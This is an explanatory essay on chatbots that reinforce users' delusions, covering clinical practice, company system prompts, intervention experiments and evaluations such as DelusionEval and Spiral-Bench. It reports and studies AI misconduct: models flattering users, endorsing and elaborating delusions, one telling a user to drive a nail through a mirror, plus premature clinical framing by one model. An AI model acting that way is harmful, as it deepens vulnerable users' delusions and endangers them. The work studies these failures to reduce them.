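A therapist who agrees with a delusion gives the patient another person who supports it, but contradicting the delusion can lead the patient to defend it. *Resist the negation reflex* (Arnold and Vakhrusheva, 2016) describes an automatic urge in therapists to deny a patient's delusion, partly to defend their own belief in a stable reality. The patient feels pushed and resists, which psychologists call reactance. Someone who has to defend a delusion also has to find new reasons for it, as Léontine did in her daily arguments with her sister Pauline.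 This is a theory, not the result of a trial. Arnold and Vakhrusheva note that clinicians widely believe confrontation is harmful, but that nobody had clearly explained why.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls the recommended middle course "non-collusive empathy". The therapist acknowledges what the person is going through without agreeing with the belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional support.

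Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis goes further and examines the belief with the patient. The UNC School of Medicine's *Delusions Roadmap* puts assessment and engagement before any cognitive technique, so the therapist first learns what the patient believes, how sure they are and how the belief is harming them. With someone who thinks the neighbours are poisoning the well, the therapist might ask what first aroused the suspicion and what else could explain it. They might then plan a water test together, agreeing beforehand what each result would mean. Otherwise, the patient can easily explain away a clean result by deciding that the neighbours bribed the laboratory. The therapy can help even if the patient keeps the belief. Someone who goes from 95% sure to 70% sure, and starts drinking the water again, is much better off.

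The evidence for this therapy is modest. A meta-analysis by Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, included in Andreou and Moritz's *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Schizophrenia* (2016), found that it reduced delusions slightly more than usual care, but not clearly more than other psychological treatments. *Does CBT for Psychosis Have an Impact on Delusions* reports an effect on two of four measures of delusions. The researchers tested whether better reasoning habits and a better self-image explained the improvement, and found that they did not. It is therefore uncertain which part of the therapy works, and a company that copies only part of it may leave that part out.

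### What a chatbot should do, in order

The steps below combine clinical practice with evidence from the chat logs on how endorsements build on each other. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on real users.

1. **Stop adding to the belief.** The model should supply no new names, proofs, enemies or tasks, even if the user asks for them. This comes first because it doesn't depend on deciding whether the user is ill.
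2. **Take back earlier endorsements.** An endorsement left standing may lead to others, given the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues found. One sentence is enough. A long confession gives the user more to interpret.
3. **Acknowledge the feeling without the claim.** "That sounds frightening" accepts the fear. "Anyone would be afraid of people like that" accepts the plot as well.
4. **State plainly what it doesn't know or can't do.** One reply printed in *AI Psychosis* (2026), a simulation study, reads "I don't have any way to confirm moderator intent." This is accurate, but a suspicious user may take it as the answer of someone who knows more than they can say. "I know nothing about the moderators except what you've told me" leaves less room for that.
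5. **Ask about sleep and safety.** Most people can answer a question about sleep without feeling accused of anything, and several nights without it are a reason to see a doctor soon. The question about safety should be direct: does the person feel safe, and are they thinking of hurting themselves or anyone else?
6. **Point to a particular person.** "Seek professional help" is hard to act on at four in the morning. "Could you ring your sister?" is easier, provided the sister is not part of the delusion.
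7. **Give crisis help where there is danger.** If the user mentions suicide, a weapon or a plan to confront someone, the emergency number goes at the top of the reply and the other steps can wait.

### A worked exchange

Suppose the piano tuner from the invented case writes to the chatbot at four in the morning that the train horn and the church bells have matched for a third night. He is scared. He reminds the chatbot that they found the pattern together, and says he is going to resign and take the first train to the depot to find out who arranges the sounds. He doesn't want his wife to know, and he asks what he should say when he gets there.

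The table breaks a poor reply and a better one into their parts.

| Poor reply | Better reply | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Three nights in a row is too consistent to be chance." | "Makers tune many horns and bells to common chords, so matches like this can happen by chance." | The poor reply gives him a new proof. The better one gives him an ordinary explanation he can check. |
| "The pattern we found has been leading here." | "I called this a pattern, and I was wrong to." | The better reply withdraws the endorsement without retelling the story. |
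| "You're right to fear whoever is behind this." | "You sound scared, and three nights of this must be exhausting." | His fear is real whether or not anyone is behind the sounds. |
| "I sense that someone at the depot is expecting you." | "I know nothing about the depot, and I'm not holding anything back." | He has treated the chatbot as a partner with its own knowledge of the plot. |
| "Take the first train, stay calm and ask who sets the tuning." | "How much have you slept this week, and do you feel safe right now?" | The poor reply turns the belief into a plan. The better one finds out how urgent the situation is. |
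| "Your wife may not be ready to hear this." | "Would you wake your wife and tell her how scared you are, before you decide anything about your job?" | The poor reply supports the secrecy. His wife is nearby, and he has described her as tired of the subject, not as part of the plot. |

The better reply leaves out a crisis line because he hasn't mentioned any danger. If he says he doesn't feel safe, or that he plans to force someone at the depot to confess, the next reply should begin with the emergency number.

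He may well ask why the chatbot has changed its mind. It can answer briefly and truthfully that it agreed too readily before. If he concludes that the company has silenced it, arguing further about horns is unlikely to help, and the chatbot can return to talking about his sleep and his wife.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, that its Claude apps give the model before every conversation. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells the model to avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis. The model may validate the person's emotions but not false beliefs. It should share its concerns openly, and can suggest a professional or a trusted person. Under the prompt, reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as losing touch with reality. Most of this was already in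 January's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), but the sentence about emotions was not.

The November prompt conflicts with two of the steps above. It tells the model to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior", which seems to rule out taking back an endorsement. The prompt gives no reason, but one may be that a long review rehearses the delusion. But if the chatbot quietly changes the subject, the user is left with its earlier endorsement, and the January prompt told Claude to own its mistakes honestly. A one-sentence retraction would avoid most of the rehearsal and still tell the user that the endorsement was wrong.

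The November prompt also tells the model not to ask safety-assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, but to express concern and offer resources. A list of screening questions can feel like an interrogation, and a chatbot can't send anyone to help in person. But without asking, it may be unable to tell a frightened person from one who is about to act. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, has no such rule, but it forbids claims about the user's mental state and any diagnosis the user has not raised.

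Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) explains that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on Claude. A company that builds a companion app this way has to write its own instructions about delusions.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under the new guidance, models should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. The taxonomies OpenAI uses in training also describe ideal and undesired replies. OpenAI published a sample conversation that month in which a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model gently tells them that no aircraft can do this.

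The two companies therefore agree on the main point, that the model should respond to the emotion without endorsing the belief. They differ on how directly it should contradict the belief. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model denies the central claim outright. In its prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to state concern openly but does not require a denial. OpenAI's taxonomies also cover unhealthy emotional attachment to the model, which the wellbeing instructions for Opus 5 do not mention.

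In *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is mostly content with OpenAI's desired replies but doubts that they are much better than the undesired ones. Mowshowitz also expects that in many cases the new behaviour will begin after some of the damage is done. The second concern is more serious because the chatbot may have been endorsing the belief for weeks by the time a user shows clear signs of psychosis.

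### Experiments that compared interventions

Aquilina and colleagues tested whether a model replies more safely if it first assesses the user. They based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases, and another language model played each user for 16 turns. The users began with no distress and progressed to thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion.

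When asked to assess the user's distress, the weaker models recognised it about equally well whether or not the user was deluded. Without any intervention, though, they often failed to direct a deluded user to help. In the most dangerous phase, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help in 37% of its replies when there was no delusion and in only 8% when there was. Aquilina and colleagues compared interventions only on four openly available models that often confirmed delusions, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 seldom did.

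| Intervention | Confirming the delusion | Enabling harm | Directing the user to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess distress, then reply | No clear change | Less, but not in delusional conversations | More |
| Assess distress and write guidance for the reply | No clear change | Less | More |
| Assess delusion, then reply | Perhaps less | No clear change | Perhaps more in delusional conversations |
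| Assess delusion and write guidance for the reply | Less | Less | More |
| Write guidance only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Summarise the conversation first | Perhaps more | No clear change | Less |
| Fixed safety instructions | Perhaps less | Perhaps less | More |

Assessing distress did almost nothing to stop replies from enabling harm in delusional conversations. It cut the odds that a reply would score worse on this measure to 0.36 of the baseline in other conversations, but only to 0.97 in delusional ones (0.36 × 2.69). Only the combination of assessing delusion and writing guidance clearly reduced confirmation of the delusion, with an odds ratio of 0.40 for delusional conversations relative to the others. The ratio for fixed safety instructions was 0.60, which could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the combination is better than fixed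 instructions, which need no extra step before each reply.

The combination also depends on recognising a delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress.

The poor result for summaries somewhat supports Anthropic's rule against recounting the conversation. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that a summary repeats the delusional content just before the model replies. But the model wrote these summaries for its own use, and they did not retract anything.

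Another finding supports stopping early. In delusional conversations, the longer a model went on accepting the user's premises, the less likely it was to refer the user to help (correlation −0.44). In the versions without a delusion, the correlation was mildly positive. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer referrals in both versions, so sympathy should not take up the whole reply.

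*AI Psychosis* tested a simpler intervention, in which the researchers gave the model a score for how delusional the user's latest message was and told it to respond accordingly. This substantially slowed the growth of delusional language in simulated conversations.

In both studies a language model played the user, so neither can show that a better reply weakens a real person's delusion. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* also reacted to each reply, so conversations under different interventions soon diverged. None of these users had a persecutory delusion, the kind that human pairs most often share.

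Older evidence suggests that talking to a model can weaken false beliefs in people who are not known to be deluded. The Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises a 2024 study in *Science* of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue against their belief, belief fell by 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically have ended at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. Specific evidence can therefore weaken many people's mistaken beliefs, but a delusion is by definition a belief that such evidence does not shift.

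### Plain correction or gentle inquiry

The conspiracy study and some of the cases support plain correction. Mr. G improved after his mother told him clearly that the Mafia plot did not exist, and Allan Brooks began to give up his theory after Gemini put its chance of being true near zero. Gentle questions also carry a risk in a chatbot that they don't in a clinic, because a question like "What makes you think the bells are connected?" invites the user to spend another hour giving evidence, and the model may then endorse some of it.

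The argument for asking about the belief is that flatly denying it may make the user resist and lose whatever trust they have in the chatbot. Pierre describes users who push back against a chatbot's safety measures, which suggests that this happens. A therapist can also use the patient's answers over many sessions and change approach when the patient becomes resistant.

How a chatbot should respond probably depends on how fixed the belief is. If the user asks whether they are wrong, the chatbot should answer plainly and give its reasons. A user who has already explained away several such answers is unlikely to accept another, so the chatbot should state its view once and then turn to how the person is coping. In either case, a chatbot that has endorsed the belief should correct it, because the mistake is its own as well as the user's.

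### Staying in the conversation or ending it

Long conversations make safe replies less likely. In *DelusionEval* (2026), by Moore, Mock and colleagues, when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the context included 350 additional earlier messages. This is an argument for ending the conversation. A rater quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) made a similar point about GPT-5, which distinguished possible from impossible ideas but kept entertaining them when it could have "shut the conversations down".

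If a chatbot ends the conversation at four in the morning, the user may have nobody else awake to talk to. They may take the ending as proof that they were close to the truth, or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The first chatbot also loses any chance to ask about sleep or suggest that they wake someone.

The model can avoid most of both problems by declining to discuss the bells any further while still helping the tuner work out whom to call. The company can also move him to a clean context, so that old endorsements no longer shape the replies. In its November prompt, Anthropic similarly advises shorter replies when a conversation seems risky, and redirection if necessary.

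### Protecting a few users or patronising many

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) cites a comparable rate of severe "reality distortion potential" for Claude. Any change in how a model replies therefore affects well over a thousand users for each one who shows these signs. Many of the others are novelists, worshippers or people with an unusual theory, and few of them want a chatbot to ask about their sleep.

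In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, Askell and Carlsmith want it to treat users as intelligent adults. They warn that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help, could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person. But for a few users, a delusion can lead to a lost job, a hospital stay or death, while unneeded caution only briefly annoys most of the others.

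The conflict is smaller for some steps than for others. A model can decline to call a false claim true with any user, because this patronises nobody. Questions about sleep and safety are more personal, so the model should save them for conversations with several warning signs. Tone matters too, and a model can evidently be less dismissive of the user's emotions without endorsing the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at not confirming delusions, but on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, Claude's replies scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5's scored 0.38.

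## Testing whether a model reinforces delusions

Even if a company gives its model careful instructions about delusions, someone has to test whether the model follows them. The result depends heavily on where the tester gets the user's side of the conversation.

### Single prompts, simulated users and replayed logs

The simplest test is to send the model one delusional message and grade the reply. This takes little effort and catches models that fail in their first reply. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Luke Nicholls and colleagues wrote a message from a user who thought his reflection was a malevolent being. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast agreed that a double was haunting him and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

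Single-prompt tests miss models that fail later in a conversation. Nicholls and colleagues rated each reply for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 when a delusional message opened the conversation, but 2.12 after 116 turns of delusional talk.

To test longer conversations, researchers often have a second language model play the user. They can then run hundreds of conversations and vary one thing at a time, but the simulated user may not behave like a real person. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues describe a simulated user that agreed to call a crisis line, then kept messaging from the ambulance and the hospital, and ChatGPT responded positively. Other researchers write a fixed script, so every model receives the same messages, but the simulated user cannot react to the replies.

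Researchers can also cut off a real chat log just before one of the chatbot's replies and have a different model write that reply. The user's words and the history are real, but the user can't react to the new reply.

### How DelusionEval works

DelusionEval, the test by Moore and colleagues, replays conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, nearly all of those in the earlier chat-log study. It has four steps:

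1. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages. They kept those in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or helping with self-harm. Two of the 16 are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. This left 589 different histories.
2. For each user message in a window, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply.
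3. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows the behaviour. Its agreement with human raters is only moderate.
4. The researchers set the reply aside and continue from the original log, so the tested model's own answers never enter the context.

A model's score for a behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it. In the table below, the "delusional" column combines four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting sentience, misrepresenting abilities and bringing in metaphysical themes. The two approximate figures are calculated from the scores for those four.

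| Model | Delusional (%) | Endorses a delusion (%) | Discourages self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 86.2 | 85.4 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | 59.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 47 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 28 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

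The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates the progress. Moore and colleagues chose these windows because the original replies were harmful, so almost any fresh set of replies would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the originals, yet it scored only 50.3% when they ran it again. Some of that gap may also come from things the replay leaves out, such as ChatGPT's standing instructions and the users' stored memories. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o, which gives a drop of about 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 42).

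Endorsement fell further, from 36.7% to 1.2%. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's remaining "delusional" score comes from metaphysical themes, and a reply can discuss souls or cosmic unity without treating anything delusional as true. The endorsement rate therefore better indicates whether a chatbot is acting as an inducer.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, as the last column shows. A company that tested only for endorsement would rate the model highly and miss that it does little to protect a user in danger.

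Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower delusional score (11.2%) than the full GPT-5.4, but the still smaller Nano scored higher (18.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 56.0%. In one conversation, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 replied that this might be the most important thing anyone had ever told it.

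Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made little difference. Setting it to high lowered GPT-5.4's delusional score by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The reasoning text of a large Qwen model suggests why reasoning may not help. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's birth. In its reasoning, the model ruled out a scientific claim to sentience but allowed that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. It then replied that this journey was the mission it was born for.

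The scores come from only 18 people's conversations. To protect them, the researchers replaced real names with invented ones, some with odd professional titles. These might lead a model to treat the conversation as a test and reply more carefully than usual. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. Moore and colleagues caution that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

### What a longer conversation does to the scores

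In a further test, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of each conversation's history. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test counts each reply separately, so the 30.0% figure does not mean that three in ten suicidal users would get no help at all.

Each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declaring love, by about 6, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier endorsements make its later ones more likely, but copying earlier replies does not seem to fully explain these increases. Longer conversations may also weaken a model's caution in some other way.

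Nicholls and colleagues found the opposite for the two safest of their five models. They wrote the user's side of a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, in which a man called Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. They then gave each model none of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by the same test messages.

| Model | Average risk across all contexts (0–3) | Effect of more context |
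|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | No clear change; already risky with none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | Riskier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | More protective replies |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | Less risky, more protective replies |

The two results may be compatible. Without any history, a question about living in a simulation could be philosophy, but 50 earlier turns about "glitches" give a careful model evidence of illness. In DelusionEval the model usually has some of the conversation already, so another few hundred messages may add little evidence of illness but a lot of delusional text. Claude Opus 4.5's protective score fits this pattern. It rose from 1.96 with no history to 2.79 with 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 with all 116. But Nicholls and colleagues used one invented conversation and usually one reply per message, so the fall may be noise.

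### Why tests rank the same model differently

Claude Sonnet 4 scored best in one scripted test and among the worst in another. *The Psychogenic Machine* uses 16 scripts of 12 messages each, in which a user drifts from everyday talk to acting on a delusion. It scores how far a model confirms the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for amplifying it. Eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst at 1.34. Models confirmed more delusions when the user hinted at the belief than when the user stated it openly.

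In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) used a slower script of 30 messages, one for each day. The user begins with stress at work and a question about online privacy. Next he notices advertisements that match his conversations at home. By day 10 he asks whether people like him are targets, and over the next three days he begins to suspect that his friends, colleagues and family are under the same influence. Four psychology students rated the replies of 15 models. By their consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 never treated any of this as a possible sign of illness.

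A model may therefore reject an open delusion but fail to detect one that the user expresses through a series of reasonable questions. The two tests also measure different things. A model can correctly explain, day after day, how advertisers track people without endorsing a plot or detecting that the user is becoming unwell.

Claude Haiku 4.5 went to the other extreme. It offered a clinical explanation on day 3, when the user had reported only a bad night and thoughts of being watched through his devices, and on 28 of the 30 days it advised him to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues call this premature. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical view by day 21 but never suggested a break from the chatbot. The study didn't include a healthy user who asks the same opening questions and then drops the subject, so it can't show how often each model would treat an ordinary worry as an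 illness.

*Lost in Delusion*, by Aquilina and colleagues, compares deluded users with their undeluded twins. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In replies to the twins, every model's rate stayed below 6%, so the failures were specific to delusional conversations. But because the twins were also distressed, the study provides little evidence about how cautious the models are with people who are well.

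Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in 11.9% of its DelusionEval replies, more than twice its rate with these simulated users. Real chat histories chosen for their harmfulness are probably harder to answer well than conversations between two language models.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the widest audit and covers more than delusions. It tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users who had 30 different psychiatric profiles. Concerning behaviour built up over several turns, and its form depended on the user. Reassurance that would help most people could reinforce the problem that kept a particular user unwell. The study has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores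 for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The tests rank developers in roughly the same order. Grok models did worst in every test that included them, most Gemini models did badly, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models did better. Results for individual models vary much more between tests, so a company shouldn't rely on just one.

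### Is the tested model the one people use?

Researchers usually access a model through its API, which lets other software send it messages. Most people use an app, which may add standing instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues compared API and app access, starting from Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech with 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns. The Decoder reported that when the test launched in summer 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

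GPT-5 was also Spiral-Bench's judge, which is a reason to doubt its own score. When Kirgis and colleagues had people grade conversations as well, GPT-5's grades agreed with each human grader's more closely than the humans' grades agreed with each other. This is only partly reassuring, because agreement among the humans was modest (a correlation of 0.41).

To compare the ChatGPT app with the API, research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team ran 56 conversations from 14 of Spiral-Bench's openings. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and delusion reinforcement, through the API as in the app. It referred the user to help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5, however, did slightly worse in the app than through the API. Researchers therefore can't estimate what users see by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

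In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5. Even so, GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

The same API model also changed within two months. In August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio. GPT-5's high Spiral-Bench score also dates from August, so it presumably belongs to another version. A score means little without the exact version, the test date and how the tester accessed the model.

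Most of the models in these tests are also no longer new. The latest models tested are Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Anthropic was already publishing prompts for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026.

### What companies report and what regulators want

Companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a measure of encouraging delusions, described in a phrase Nicholls and colleagues quote as "extreme cases of sycophancy involving broader disconnection from reality". Anthropic reported that the model did markedly better than the previous generation. Scores for extreme cases can improve while milder endorsements continue, and a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, still endorsed delusions in about one in eight DelusionEval replies.

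Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks rather than psychological harm to users, according to Nicholls and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues cite a lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that the company's system card for GPT-5 revealed badly inadequate testing for psychological harm, though the lawsuit presents only one side of a dispute.

The US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health. That December, 42 states demanded that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues note. California has required break reminders for children since January 2026. These reminders address how long a user talks, but not whether the replies endorse a delusion.

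Officials checking whether a company had met the states' demand would need tests like these and would face the same problems as the researchers. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an API that behaves like the app and to be open about model updates. Without both, a regulator could approve one version while the public used another.

### Does the model start the delusion?

Nearly all of these tests begin with a user who already has a delusion or is scripted to develop one. They measure persistence, meaning whether a model would keep the belief going. They can't measure authority, because no real person is there to defer to the chatbot, and they reveal little about origin, meaning whether the belief started with the chatbot.

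The best evidence on whether chatbots originate delusional content comes from Nicholls and colleagues, who scored models from 0 to 3 for elaboration, meaning new delusional content that the user did not supply. GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.05, GPT-4o 1.44 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.08. Given the full conversation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.67 and explained Lee's visual hallucinations as "latency artifacts" of the simulation. Some models clearly invent parts of a delusion, though here they were building on one that Lee had already brought to them.

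*AI Psychosis* comes closer to testing users without delusions. Delusion-related language rose over the conversation among simulated users in the treatment group, but stayed level or fell slightly in the control group. The control result is mildly reassuring. However, the score was based on the simulated user's words, so it would miss a strange claim by the chatbot that the simulated user ignored, even though a lonely person might not ignore it.

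A proper test would use a neutral user who asks ordinary questions about subjects that sometimes lead people into delusions, such as pi, dreams, a dead relative or machine consciousness. The user would then write only things like "go on" or "is that right?" Raters would count the conversations in which the chatbot was first to make an impossible claim or to tell the user that they had been chosen. Allan Brooks's conversation began in much this way, with a question about pi and one vague remark.

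A test of whether a model starts delusional ideas in neutral conversations would have to be large. If a model did this in one conversation in 10,000, a rate invented for illustration, researchers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At the same rate, if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one neutral conversation a week, it would happen to 90,000 of them each week, though most would presumably dismiss the idea.

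### Can it recover after endorsing one?

GPT-5.4's endorsement score is partly evidence of recovery. In the windows chosen for endorsement, the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion in 85.4% of its replies. GPT-5.4 continued from that history and did so in only 1.2% of its own. In Lee's conversation, GPT-5.2 Instant went further and apologised for replies that an older model had written, saying that "earlier, I should have redirected much more firmly".

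Both results show that a model can stop endorsing a delusion when it did not write the earlier endorsements. Abandoning its own endorsements may be harder, because whatever in its training and context led it to endorse the delusion is still there. GPT-4o, given Lee's full conversation, kept endorsing the delusion even when he asked whether he was unwell, assuring him that "we are on the right track".

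Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it had "systematized the delusions", but only after the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test. Before that, it had tried to limit the harm while still treating the delusions as true. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, telling him that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. This reply would pass a test that scored only the medical advice, although it gives Lee another reason to believe in the glitches.

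Weilnhammer and colleagues found that intervening early reduced concerning behaviour. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that the effect persisted for five further turns, so some recovery may last, though five turns is a small part of a conversation that may run to hundreds.

To test recovery directly, researchers would have a model talk with a simulated user until the model endorsed a delusion by itself. They would then copy the conversation and continue each copy differently. The user would ask whether the claim was really true in one copy, bring contrary evidence in another, change the subject and return to the claim an hour later in a third, and carry on as certain as before in a fourth. The researchers would record how many replies passed before the model stopped endorsing the claim, and whether it told the user that it had been wrong. A model that corrected itself when asked might have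 helped Brooks early on, but someone who has stopped doubting will not ask, so they need a model that corrects itself unprompted.
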